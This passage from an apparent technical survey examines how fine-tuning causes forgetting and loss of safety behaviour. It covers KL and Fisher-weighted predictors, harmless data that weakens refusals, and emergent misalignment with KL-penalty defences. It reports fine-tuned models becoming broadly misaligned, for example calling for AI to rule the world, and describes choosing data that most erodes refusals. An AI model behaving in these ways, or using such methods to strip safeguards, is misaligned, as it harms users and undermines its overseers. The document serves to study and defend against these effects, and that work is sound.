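Small batches add a risk that the ideal calculation leaves out. If only 1% of a model's responses are in the old style, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none of them, and the update from such a batch acts like training on new data alone. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan suggest adding old examples to the batches and reweighting them so that the average update stays the same. Adding 5% old examples would reduce the chance of a batch without any to about 2%.

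### Does the direction of the weight change matter?

The classifier experiment did not settle whether Fisher weighting predicts forgetting better than plain distance. *MIXSD* (2026) reports that, in language models, Fisher-weighted displacement correlates with forgetting far more strongly than raw displacement does, and concludes that the direction of an update matters more than its size.

There is a good mathematical reason to expect KL divergence to predict forgetting. *MIXSD* defines forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on reference text. If the original model wrote the responses in that text, this rise equals the forward KL on the reference prompts. Fisher-weighted distance approximates that KL for small edits if the Fisher matrix is computed on the same prompts, but raw distance has no such connection.

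The experiments taught Qwen3 models facts about an invented world. SFT on fixed answers lowered Qwen3-8B's average on five general benchmarks from 72.2% to 46.1%. MixSD instead builds each training answer from the model's own tokens, drawing each one either from the model with the new fact in its prompt or from the model without it. With an even mix of the two, Qwen3-8B learned 97% of the facts and scored 72.4% on the benchmarks.

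The researchers attribute this to how probable the training answers were under the original model. They measure it with the average negative log-probability per token, which is appealing as an early warning because a developer can compute it before training. But training on answers the model wrote itself doesn't always prevent forgetting. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 56.5% to 14.3% after ordinary SFT, and to 8.6% when the model generated every training token with the fact in its prompt. Self-SFT also caused heavy forgetting in the Princeton experiments.

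CPO provides separate evidence that it matters which weights move. Luo and colleagues use each weight's movement during an earlier task as an easily computed substitute for its Fisher value, reasoning that weights with a strong influence on the outputs tend to receive larger updates. On the 4B model, penalising further movement in the weights that had moved most raised final accuracy from 55.9% to 67.3%, while penalising an equally large random set raised it only to 56.2%. The form of the penalty also mattered, since a squared penalty on the same chosen weights reached only 57.4%. Like the FisherEdit results on fact editing, these results show that knowing which weights matter helps when restraining an update, but they do not show how well that information would rank finished updates.

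Shenfeld and colleagues also fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the original model and each trained model, and compared which paragraphs the models represented as similar to one another. On a scale where 1 means each paragraph has the same neighbours in both models, the RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. The paragraphs were unrelated to the training task, so SFT had changed how the model represents ordinary text. This makes it less likely that the SFT model's lower benchmark scores came only from answer format. However, this is another comparison between RL and SFT, and KL on the new task already predicts correctly which of those forgets more.

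### Using KL to choose between edits

A developer comparing several candidate edits for the same task can use KL on that task as a quick first filter. If one candidate's KL is ten times another's, as it often was between SFT and RL, the one with the higher KL has probably forgotten more. If the values are within a factor of two, there is little evidence for preferring the lower one. Knowing how much forgetting accompanies a KL value on one task is almost no help in interpreting the same value on another, particularly when KL is a total over responses of different lengths.

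KL on old inputs is probably the better predictor, because it measures the change where the damage would occur and comes with a guarantee, though a loose one. Until someone compares the two on the same models, it makes sense to compute both, with a separate old-task figure for each ability the developer wants to keep.

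## Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals: testing a Fisher-weighted measure

Fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary data can remove much of its ability to refuse dangerous requests, which is one of the abilities developers most want to keep. Springer and colleagues explain this loss with the Fisher matrix, and use the matrix to build the Overlap Score, a Fisher-weighted measure meant to flag unsafe edits from the weights alone. In their tests, the score mostly flags data that a careful reader would already distrust, and it does worst on harmless-looking data, where a warning would be most useful.

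### Ordinary data, weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models became more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than after training on harmful examples. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) measured how much the choice of harmless data matters. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and sent it 520 harmful requests, none of which the original model had fully answered.

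| 100 training examples | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Random Alpaca | 13.0% |
| Random Alpaca, answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Random GSM8K (school maths problems) | 41.0% |
| Alpaca, selected by gradient | 66.5% |
| Explicitly harmful | 65.8% |

For the fourth row, He and colleagues selected Alpaca examples whose gradients resembled those of ten harmful answers and differed from those of refusals to the same requests. Many of the selected examples were lists or calculations. They conjecture that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a response, so training on answers that begin with "1." may make the model less likely to begin with "I'm sorry".

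The effect varies a lot between models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) fine-tuned three guard models, which screen requests for other systems, on Alpaca. Refusals fell from 85% to 0% in one and from 35% to 5% in another, but rose from 5% to 15% in the third.

### How training could curve towards unsafe behaviour

Earlier studies suggest that safe behaviour depends on a small part of a network. In one study that Springer and colleagues cite, removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed the safe behaviour. There is no obvious reason for maths training to affect that part, and an update in a random direction would almost certainly miss it. Springer and colleagues propose that maths training also misses it at first, but that the training path then curves towards it.

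Let $F$ be the Fisher matrix on safety prompts. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction, meaning how steeply the KL on safety prompts rises as the weights move along it. Let $P$ project onto the few directions with the largest eigenvalues. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and $H$ that loss's matrix of second derivatives. Springer and colleagues' Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

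1. A few eigenvalues of $F$ are large and the rest add up to almost nothing.
2. The first training step almost misses the sensitive directions, so $\|Pg\|$ is close to zero.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path into them, so $\|F^{1/2}PHg\|$ is at least some $\gamma > 0$.

Suppose training follows the gradient continuously, with $\theta'(t) = -g(\theta(t))$. Differentiating again gives $\theta''(t) = Hg$ at the start, so

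$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3).$$

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, by part 2. The second does, by part 3, so the drift into them grows with the square of time. By the second-order expansion of KL, the safety loss is about half the squared Fisher-weighted length of that drift:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\tfrac{t^2}{2}F^{1/2}PHg\big\|^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{8}\,\gamma^2 t^4.$$

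A model with two weights shows how the training path can bend toward weights that affect refusals. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-u - cuv$, and let refusals depend only on $v$, with safety loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda v^2$. At $u = v = 0$, the gradient points only along $u$, so the first step looks safe. But as $u$ grows, $v$ changes at rate $cu$. After training time $t$, $u$ is about $t$ and $v$ is about $ct^2/2$. The safety loss is then about $\lambda c^2t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

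### Does the fourth-power law hold?

The derivation assumes that the original model's responses to safety prompts exactly match the ideal ones, although a weaker condition would be enough. It also assumes a smooth loss, a short training time and infinitely small steps of plain gradient descent. Real fine-tuning takes finite steps, usually with an optimiser such as AdamW that rescales each weight's step, so the weights can follow a path that curves differently.

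The proof also has a gap. The quadratic formula for the safety loss has an error that grows with the cube of the distance moved, and that distance is proportional to $t$. The final bound is therefore a term in $t^4$ minus an error of order $t^3$. For small $t$ the error is larger, so the bound guarantees nothing in early training, the period the law is supposed to describe.

A direct expansion partly repairs this. If the first step leaves the probability of every safety response unchanged to first order, the log-probabilities start to change only at order $t^2$. The KL is about half the mean square of those changes, so it grows as $t^4$. But its coefficient also depends on the second derivative of the log-probabilities along $g$, which $\gamma$ omits and which could cancel some of the drift. If the first step only approximately avoids the sensitive directions, the KL also has a small $t^2$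 term, which dominates when $t$ is small enough.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment inevitable, but it is inevitable only if part 3 of their condition holds, and they did not measure $\gamma$ in any model. They say that the necessary curvature calculation is too expensive. That is true of the whole matrix $H$, but the condition needs only the product $Hg$, which two gradients are enough to approximate:

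$$Hg \approx \frac{g(\theta + hg) - g(\theta)}{h} \quad \text{for a small step } h.$$

They did not measure the $t^4$ growth either. A log-log plot of KL on safety prompts against training time, made from frequent checkpoints, would show whether the slope is near 4 or near 2.

The nearest measurement comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved in "danger directions", which they obtained by training copies of the model on harmful data. While this movement grew from 0 to 6.0, a safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. The score's slow and then rapid fall fits a fourth-power law, but the movement doesn't fit the theory because it was fastest at the start, when the theory predicts that drift has barely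 begun. This does not refute the theory, since danger directions aren't Fisher eigenvectors, but it shows that refusals can collapse late without the weights moving faster at that point.

### Computing the Overlap Score

The Overlap Score applies the quadratic formula to a finished edit, one weight matrix at a time:

1. Compute the gradient of the original model's log-probability for each of 100 safe completions from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.
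2. Compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random matrix $R$ of plus and minus signs, then average the products of these vectors with themselves to get a 4,096 by 4,096 Fisher matrix $F_R$.
3. Fine-tune the model, subtract the old weights from the new ones to get $\Delta W$, and compress that with the same $R$.
4. Compute $\mathrm{OS} = (R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W))^\top F_R\,(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W))$, where $\mathrm{vec}$ lists the entries of the matrix in one column.

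This is the empirical Fisher, and treating each weight matrix separately leaves out interactions between them.

The computed eigenvalues fall off steeply, as part 1 of the condition requires. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so some of that steepness comes from using so few gradients.

### Seven datasets, two models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The datasets include SamSum, a collection of dialogues to summarise, and Alpaca Top 100, a set that He and colleagues selected using gradients. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

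| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K Random 100 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
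| Explicitly harmful | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama did not become more harmful after LoRA training on SamSum or GSM8K.

Under full fine-tuning, they report high overlap for the two bad-advice sets and the explicitly harmful set, and substantially lower overlap for the benign sets. The exception was Alpaca Top 100, which made Llama nearly as harmful as the financial advice did, but whose overlap was hard to distinguish from that of the benign sets. They suggest that noise from the random projection or Alpaca's variety could explain this.

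GSM8K on Qwen looks like a second exception. Springer and colleagues count GSM8K as benign, yet full fine-tuning on it raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42. That is much closer to the 3.86 for bad medical advice than to the 2.15 for SamSum. On Llama, the same examples raised harmfulness only to 1.38. A good predictor would need to be high for GSM8K on Qwen and low on Llama. If Qwen's overlap on GSM8K was as low as their description of the benign sets implies, the overlap score failed to predict a serious loss of refusals.

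Without those two sets, the score separates summaries and random instructions from bad advice and harmful answers, a distinction anyone could make by reading a few examples.

### Direction or just distance?

Springer and colleagues plot the scores layer by layer and don't compare them with plain parameter distance. That comparison matters because the random projection mixes plain distance into the score. With the signs in $R$ scaled to $\pm 1/64$ so that lengths are right on average, the expected contribution of one safety gradient $s$ is approximately

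$$(s \cdot \Delta W)^2 + \frac{\|s\|^2\,\|\Delta W\|^2}{4096}.$$

The first term is the overlap that the score should measure. The second depends only on the lengths of the two vectors, and it is the larger term whenever the cosine similarity between them is below $1/64$, or about 0.016. Similarities that small are realistic, since He et al. found an average of 0.01 between the gradients of GSM8K examples and harmful ones, and 0.05 for list examples. So a dataset could score highly just because training on it moved the weights further. Dividing each score by $\|\Delta W\|^2$ would show how much of the separation is due to direction.

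With LoRA, the score did not track harmfulness clearly. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weight matrices, making the original Fisher matrix less relevant. They also suggest that LoRA may strengthen the second-order bend. But the quadratic formula depends only on the starting weights and the total change, not on the training method, so it should fit a small enough LoRA edit as well as it fits a small edit from full fine-tuning. The failure suggests that the edits were too large for the formula or that the estimate of the Fisher matrix was too rough. *SafeAnchor* (2026) computes a safety Fisher matrix on the LoRA parameters themselves and again finds a few dominant directions, but uses them to protect safety during training, not to rank finished edits.

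### Flatter curvature, but still fragile

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues published measurements that support part of this account and correct another part. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, starting from either the released model or a version with extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer.

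| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| With 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| With about 10,000 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

LoRA prevented most of the early damage, but not the later damage. It is not a general safeguard. In Springer and colleagues' experiment, training on GSM8K made Qwen slightly more harmful with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K.

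As supporting evidence, Guo and colleagues found that curvature was more concentrated for safety prompts than for science questions. They computed Fisher matrices on 100 inputs of each kind. The top direction accounted for 49% of the sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues for safety and 27% for science. Sample size does not explain the difference, since both sets were the same size, but similar wording might, because refusals resemble one another more than answers about science do.

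Extra safety training reduced the largest safety eigenvalues about 100-fold across most layers, which corrects Springer and colleagues' description of aligned behaviour as sitting in sharply curved directions. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness in the last layer's MLP output matrix rose 11.2-fold for safety but only 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that benign training disrupts a narrow output route that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

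These changes in sharpness may result from stronger or weaker refusals rather than cause them. The empirical Fisher uses the squared gradient of the log-probability of a given refusal. For a single token with probability $p$, the squared gradient with respect to the token's logit is proportional to $(1-p)^2$. Raising $p$ from 90% to 99% therefore shrinks it 100-fold, even if the network routes information the same way. Training that makes refusals less probable increases it.

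Whatever its cause, the flattening is a problem for a Fisher-weighted distance computed on the original model. If the curvature is 100 times smaller, the same movement gives a score 100 times smaller. Yet fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of unsafe answers from 0% to 59.6% in the model with the most safety training. As with the image classifier, the formula can underrate large edits to confident answers, and a model that refuses almost every harmful request is confident in those refusals.

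Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the response begins. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing over complying. They take this as evidence that the final layer causes the change, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because copying that activation also carries over almost all the effects of the earlier layers. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after it.

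Their recovery experiments are more persuasive and indicate that the models kept the ability to refuse. After the 100-example runs, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. Starting each response with a refusal phrase cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 safety examples.

The damage was less specific to safety than Guo and colleagues suggest, at least in Llama. Its score on the MMLU exam fell from 68.6% in the released model to 55.0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples and 28.0% after 5,000, where guessing would give about 25%. The damage was more specific to safety in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After 100 examples, its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, but the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

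### More harmful or more cautious?

The Overlap Score is a quadratic form, so it gives $\Delta W$ and $-\Delta W$ the same value. An edit that weakens refusals therefore scores the same as one that moves the weights equally far in the opposite direction. A high score can indicate a large change in safety behaviour, but not whether the model has become more dangerous or more cautious. Scoring a few models after extra refusal training would show how often this causes false alarms.

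The sensitive directions may not be specific to safety, either. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) took the strongest directions of the weight changes that had made five Llama and Qwen models safe. They then fine-tuned the models on maths or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. This preserved more of the maths gain, but also more of the harm, than keeping an equally large part in random directions. When they trained on a mixture of the two and removed those directions from the update, harmfulness and maths accuracy both fell. The directions came from weight changes, not a Fisher matrix, so Fisher eigenvectors might still be more specific to safety. But the results fit the idea that some directions strongly affect nearly everything a model does.

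Signed measures avoid the first problem. Wang and colleagues score each training example by how closely its update aligns with the danger direction, minus how closely it aligns with a safety direction obtained from preference training. An example that pushes the model towards refusing gets a low or negative score.

### Warnings before training

The Overlap Score can be used to audit an edit only after training, because its formula contains $\Delta W$, which does not exist before then. It therefore cannot be used to screen fine-tuning data, although Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk in advance from the data and the Fisher matrix alone.

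Gradients at the starting weights can identify which harmless examples will weaken refusals most. Alpaca examples were ranked by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful answers, minus their similarity to those of refusals. After fine-tuning on the top 100, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 66.5% of harmful requests, compared with 3.8% after fine-tuning on the bottom 100. The same ranking on GSM8K gave 53.4% and 19.4%, with similar maths accuracy (21.0% and 19.2%). So the first training step already gives a lot of information about the damage. Springer and colleagues allow for data that overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, but their fourth-power law covers only data that doesn't.

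Guo and colleagues dispute the importance of these gradients. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Alpaca examples least similar to harmful ones, it still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. However, their description of the ranking mentions only similarity to harmful answers. He and colleagues had already found that ranking unreliable, with a rate of 53.1% after training on their 100 lowest-ranked examples. The rate fell to 3.8% when they also subtracted similarity to refusals, so a fair test would need to include that step. Another selection method did worse in Guo and colleagues' tests, and for the model with the most safety training, the examples it rated safer caused more damage than random ones.

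The approach also scales to large datasets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared 939,343 training examples against unsafe responses in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They used gradients from only the last four blocks of the network and left out the curvature correction of the method they built on. Removing the 20% of examples most similar to unsafe responses reduced the success of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22% and mostly preserved the model's other abilities.

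Springer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the loss of safety equals the forward KL on safety prompts, so an auditor who has the models from before and after a finished edit can compute the KL directly instead of approximating it. The auditor should report the first ten or so response tokens separately, because a refusal usually begins there and an average over a long answer would dilute the change. KL doesn't show the direction of the change either, but with both models loaded, the auditor can check it by sampling answers to the same 520 requests, which takes modest extra work.

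## Narrow harmful fine-tuning: KL penalties and the size of the weight change

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful data can make it broadly harmful, which is called emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is a good test for measures of collateral change because the same training data can produce either a model that is harmful only on the training topic or one that is also harmful beyond it, and researchers have built and measured both.

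### Insecure code and broad harm

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model's answers praised the Nazis, called for AI to rule the world and suggested muffins made with antifreeze to a user who was tired of their husband (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025).

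An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) sets out the usual rule, under which an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. The coherence condition excludes gibberish. By this rule, the original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers. The insecure-code model gave them 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only about 6% on a set of 48, so rates from different question sets are not comparable.

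Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code written for the same requests caused no misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The effect therefore depends on what the answers imply about the assistant as well as on their text. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on these results, Evans (2025) adds that the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, so a refusal test would have missed much of the change.

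Before publication, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising they would find different possible results. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising", especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The researchers rated surprise and did not make forecasts, but their ratings suggest that most experts would not have foreseen these results from reading the training data.

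The effect is less uniform than the first reports implied. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Further training seemed to reverse it quickly, but much of that apparent speed disappeared once they controlled for response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore scores the shift from the original model and pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

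### Forcing the harm to stay narrow

Evans suggests that the harm spreads because insecure code is more probable from a malicious assistant than from a helpful one, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Being malicious only about code would fit the data just as well, but no training example penalises malice elsewhere.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to give bad medical advice without making it broadly misaligned. They first mixed good advice on other topics into the training data, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. Diluting the bad advice one to twelve removed the broad harm completely, but the model then barely learned to give bad medical advice.

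They then added a KL penalty on other topics. GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples as structurally similar questions in fields such as finance, with both good and bad answers. They applied the penalty only to this text and used the ordinary loss to train the model on the bad medical advice.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
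| Diluted one to twelve with good advice on other topics | Under 5% | 0% |
| KL penalty on other topics | Up to 65% | 0% |

So the model could learn the narrow behaviour, but ordinary training did not produce that result. To find out why, Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and broad solutions in three forms: a single steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA.

- They rescaled each learned change to a range of sizes and recorded the training loss at each. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that lowest loss was still higher than the broad solution's.
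- They replaced each learned matrix or vector $x$ with $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$, where $y$ is noise at right angles to $x$. At every noise level $\varepsilon$, the narrow solution's loss rose more.

These findings may not be independent. If $y$ has the same length as $x$, as the square root suggests, then a longer solution receives more noise at the same $\varepsilon$, which explains some of its fragility.

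Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried another way to find a narrow, less harmful solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run had substantially better alignment at an equal or lower training loss. In most of their model and dataset combinations, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. Within one dataset, the training loss therefore gives a rough ranking of the side effects, but it can't distinguish a broad solution from the narrow one that a KL penalty produces.

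### Parameter distance puts the two edits in the wrong order

If the broadly harmful solution needs a smaller weight change, it counts as the milder edit when measured by parameter distance. A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose an edit $(w_1, w_2)$ adds $3w_1 + w_2$ to the score of a harmful answer on medical questions and $3w_1$ on all other questions. The first weight affects all the assistant's answers, and the second affects only medical ones. Suppose also that the training data require an increase of 3 on medical questions.

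| Edit | Length | Increase on medical questions | Increase on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.9, 0.3)$ | 0.95 | 3 | 2.7 |
| $(0, 3)$ | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Every gradient on the medical data points along $(3, 1)$, so gradient descent goes straight to the short, broad edit. Whatever the numbers, the shortest edit that fits the data and leaves other topics alone can't be shorter than the shortest edit that fits the data, because it is itself one of the edits that fit the data.

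The measurements agree with this, with two qualifications. Soligo and colleagues say that the narrow solution's best norm was "typically" larger, so the order need not reverse in every case. They also compared norms at the scale with the lowest loss, which is not always the scale at which training stopped. Still, parameter distance did worse here than in the image classifier, where it was only a weak predictor, because the solution with the smaller norm was usually the one that spread the harm.

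Parameter distance is more informative when measured along a single direction. Some models trained with a weaker KL penalty gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the learned weight change. Training had moved the weights in the direction that produces broad misalignment, but the penalty had kept the movement too small to show in the answers. This suggests that any edit can be checked by multiplying $\Delta\theta$ by two or three and running the behavioural tests again.

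The broad solution, which was the more harmful one, had about twice the narrow solution's KL from the original model on both general and medical questions. The result on general questions is almost guaranteed, because the penalty held down the narrow solution's KL on non-medical topics. The medical result is more informative, since the penalty didn't cover medicine. It shows that KL measured only on inputs from the new task would still have identified the more harmful edit, much as it separated SFT from RL in the forgetting experiments. But the broad solution also fitted the medical data better, which would raise its KL there even if it did no harm elsewhere. The comparison also covers only one model and one topic.

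A Fisher-weighted distance might correct the order too. Nadaf extracted eight directions shared by the published weight changes of three broadly misaligned versions of the same Qwen model. The total curvature along these directions was 6.9 times that along a matched random set, so Fisher weighting would count a short move in the broad direction more heavily. Nadaf did not measure a narrow solution, whose directions may be just as sensitive.

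### A KL penalty on the training data itself

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models may not know which other topics to protect. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested defences that such a company could apply to any customer's data:

- A KL penalty computed on the customer's own training examples, with weight $\lambda = 0.1$
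- A penalty on the squared distance between the activations of the trained and original models on the same examples, a method known as LDIFS
- Persona-vector steering, which adds an "evil" vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards, so that training has less reason to move the weights in that direction
- Inoculation prompting, which puts an instruction to be evil in the system prompt during training and removes it afterwards
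- Interleaving, which adds 5% of harmless instruction-following examples, either at random or selected

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets (insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice) and tested whether each defence stopped the spread while still letting the model learn the narrow behaviour. They also trained on three harmless tasks: arithmetic with the meanings of plus and times swapped, question answering in Faroese, and school maths, which used RL on a 3-billion-weight Qwen model. The first three columns below are averages over the four harmful datasets, and all figures are percentages.

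| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained topic | Swapped operators, correct | Faroese, correct | Maths with RL, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| Fine-tuning, no defence | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL on training data | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Activation distance | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 29.4 | 39.5 | Not tested |
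| Persona-vector steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 34.9 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 36.1 | 40.3 | Not tested |

Most of these scores come from single runs, so small differences mean little. The KL penalty cut broad misalignment by 92% and gave the most coherent answers of any defence. But it nearly halved the narrow learning and completely prevented the model from learning the swapped-operator task.

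A stronger penalty reduces both broad misalignment and the trained behaviour. At $\lambda = 0.03$, broad misalignment was still 10.7%, and the trained behaviour was almost intact at 34.4%. At $\lambda = 0.3$, broad misalignment was practically zero, but most of the learning was also lost, with the trained behaviour at 4.5%. Between these two values, the penalty reduced broad misalignment faster than it reduced the trained behaviour. This fits the finding that the broad solution has a higher KL even on questions about the trained topic, since a KL penalty on those questions would then penalise the broad solution more.

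The activation-distance result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kaczér and colleagues probably used penalty weights too low to test the method. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 1 hardly changed either broad misalignment or narrow learning, and a penalty strong enough to restrain the model should have affected at least one of them.

### Why this penalty also blocks wanted learning

The training data asks for new answers on certain prompts, and the penalty asks for the old answers on the same prompts. Take one token that the training answer always contains. Let $a$ be its probability under the original model and $p$ its probability after training. Kaczér and colleagues write the penalty with the trained model first, which suggests reverse KL, so the loss for this token is

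$$-\log p \;+\; \lambda\Big[p\log\frac{p}{a} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-a}\Big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the probability at which learning stops:

$$\frac{1}{p} = \lambda \log\frac{p\,(1-a)}{(1-p)\,a}.$$

| Original probability $a$ | Final probability, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Final probability, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 69% | 9% |

So a modest penalty hardly affects answers that the original model considered reasonably likely, but it makes answers with almost no original probability hard to learn. If the original model gave each of five tokens in an answer a one-in-a-million probability, the fine-tuned model would produce that answer correctly only about 15% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$. Swapping plus and times requires such answers, because the original model is confident in ordinary arithmetic. In the Faroese task, the answer is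 a phrase from a passage in the prompt, so the right words were probably never that unlikely.

The calculation doesn't fully explain the score of zero on swapped operators. Training made only one pass through the data, and the penalty may also have slowed learning before the model reached this limit. The direction of KL would also matter. With forward KL, which puts the original model first, the best $p$ is $(1 + \lambda a)/(1+\lambda)$, or about 91% at $\lambda = 0.1$ however small $a$ is. A provider that wants to keep a penalty on training data could therefore try forward KL, which Kaczér and colleagues don't report testing separately.

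### Comparing the two placements

A perfect narrow edit gives the new answers on the training topic and the original answers everywhere else. If the penalty covers only other topics, its value for this edit is zero, so the edit remains the best solution at any $\lambda$. If the penalty also covers the training topic, its value for this edit is positive, and any $\lambda$ above zero pulls training away from the edit. A penalty on other topics can still slow learning, because all topics share the same weights, but it doesn't directly oppose the intended edit.

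In the medical experiments, with the penalty on other topics, the rate of bad medical advice stayed at up to 65% while misalignment on general questions was 0%. With the penalty on the training data, misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' 7B model fell from 51.7% to 35.8% on medical questions and from 19.8% to 1.6% on general ones. The models and test questions differ, so only the pattern is comparable. The penalty on other topics kept the narrow behaviour, while the penalty on the training data reduced it by about a third.

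Someone has to choose which other topics to protect. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested how well such protection works with limited data. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and compared seven methods, each using the same set of about 300 examples of helpful and harmless chat as a proxy for good behaviour. A KL penalty on these examples was among the best methods, performing as well as one that trains on pairs of good and bad answers. Simply adding the examples to the training data slightly reduced alignment. Every method still traded some task performance for better alignment.

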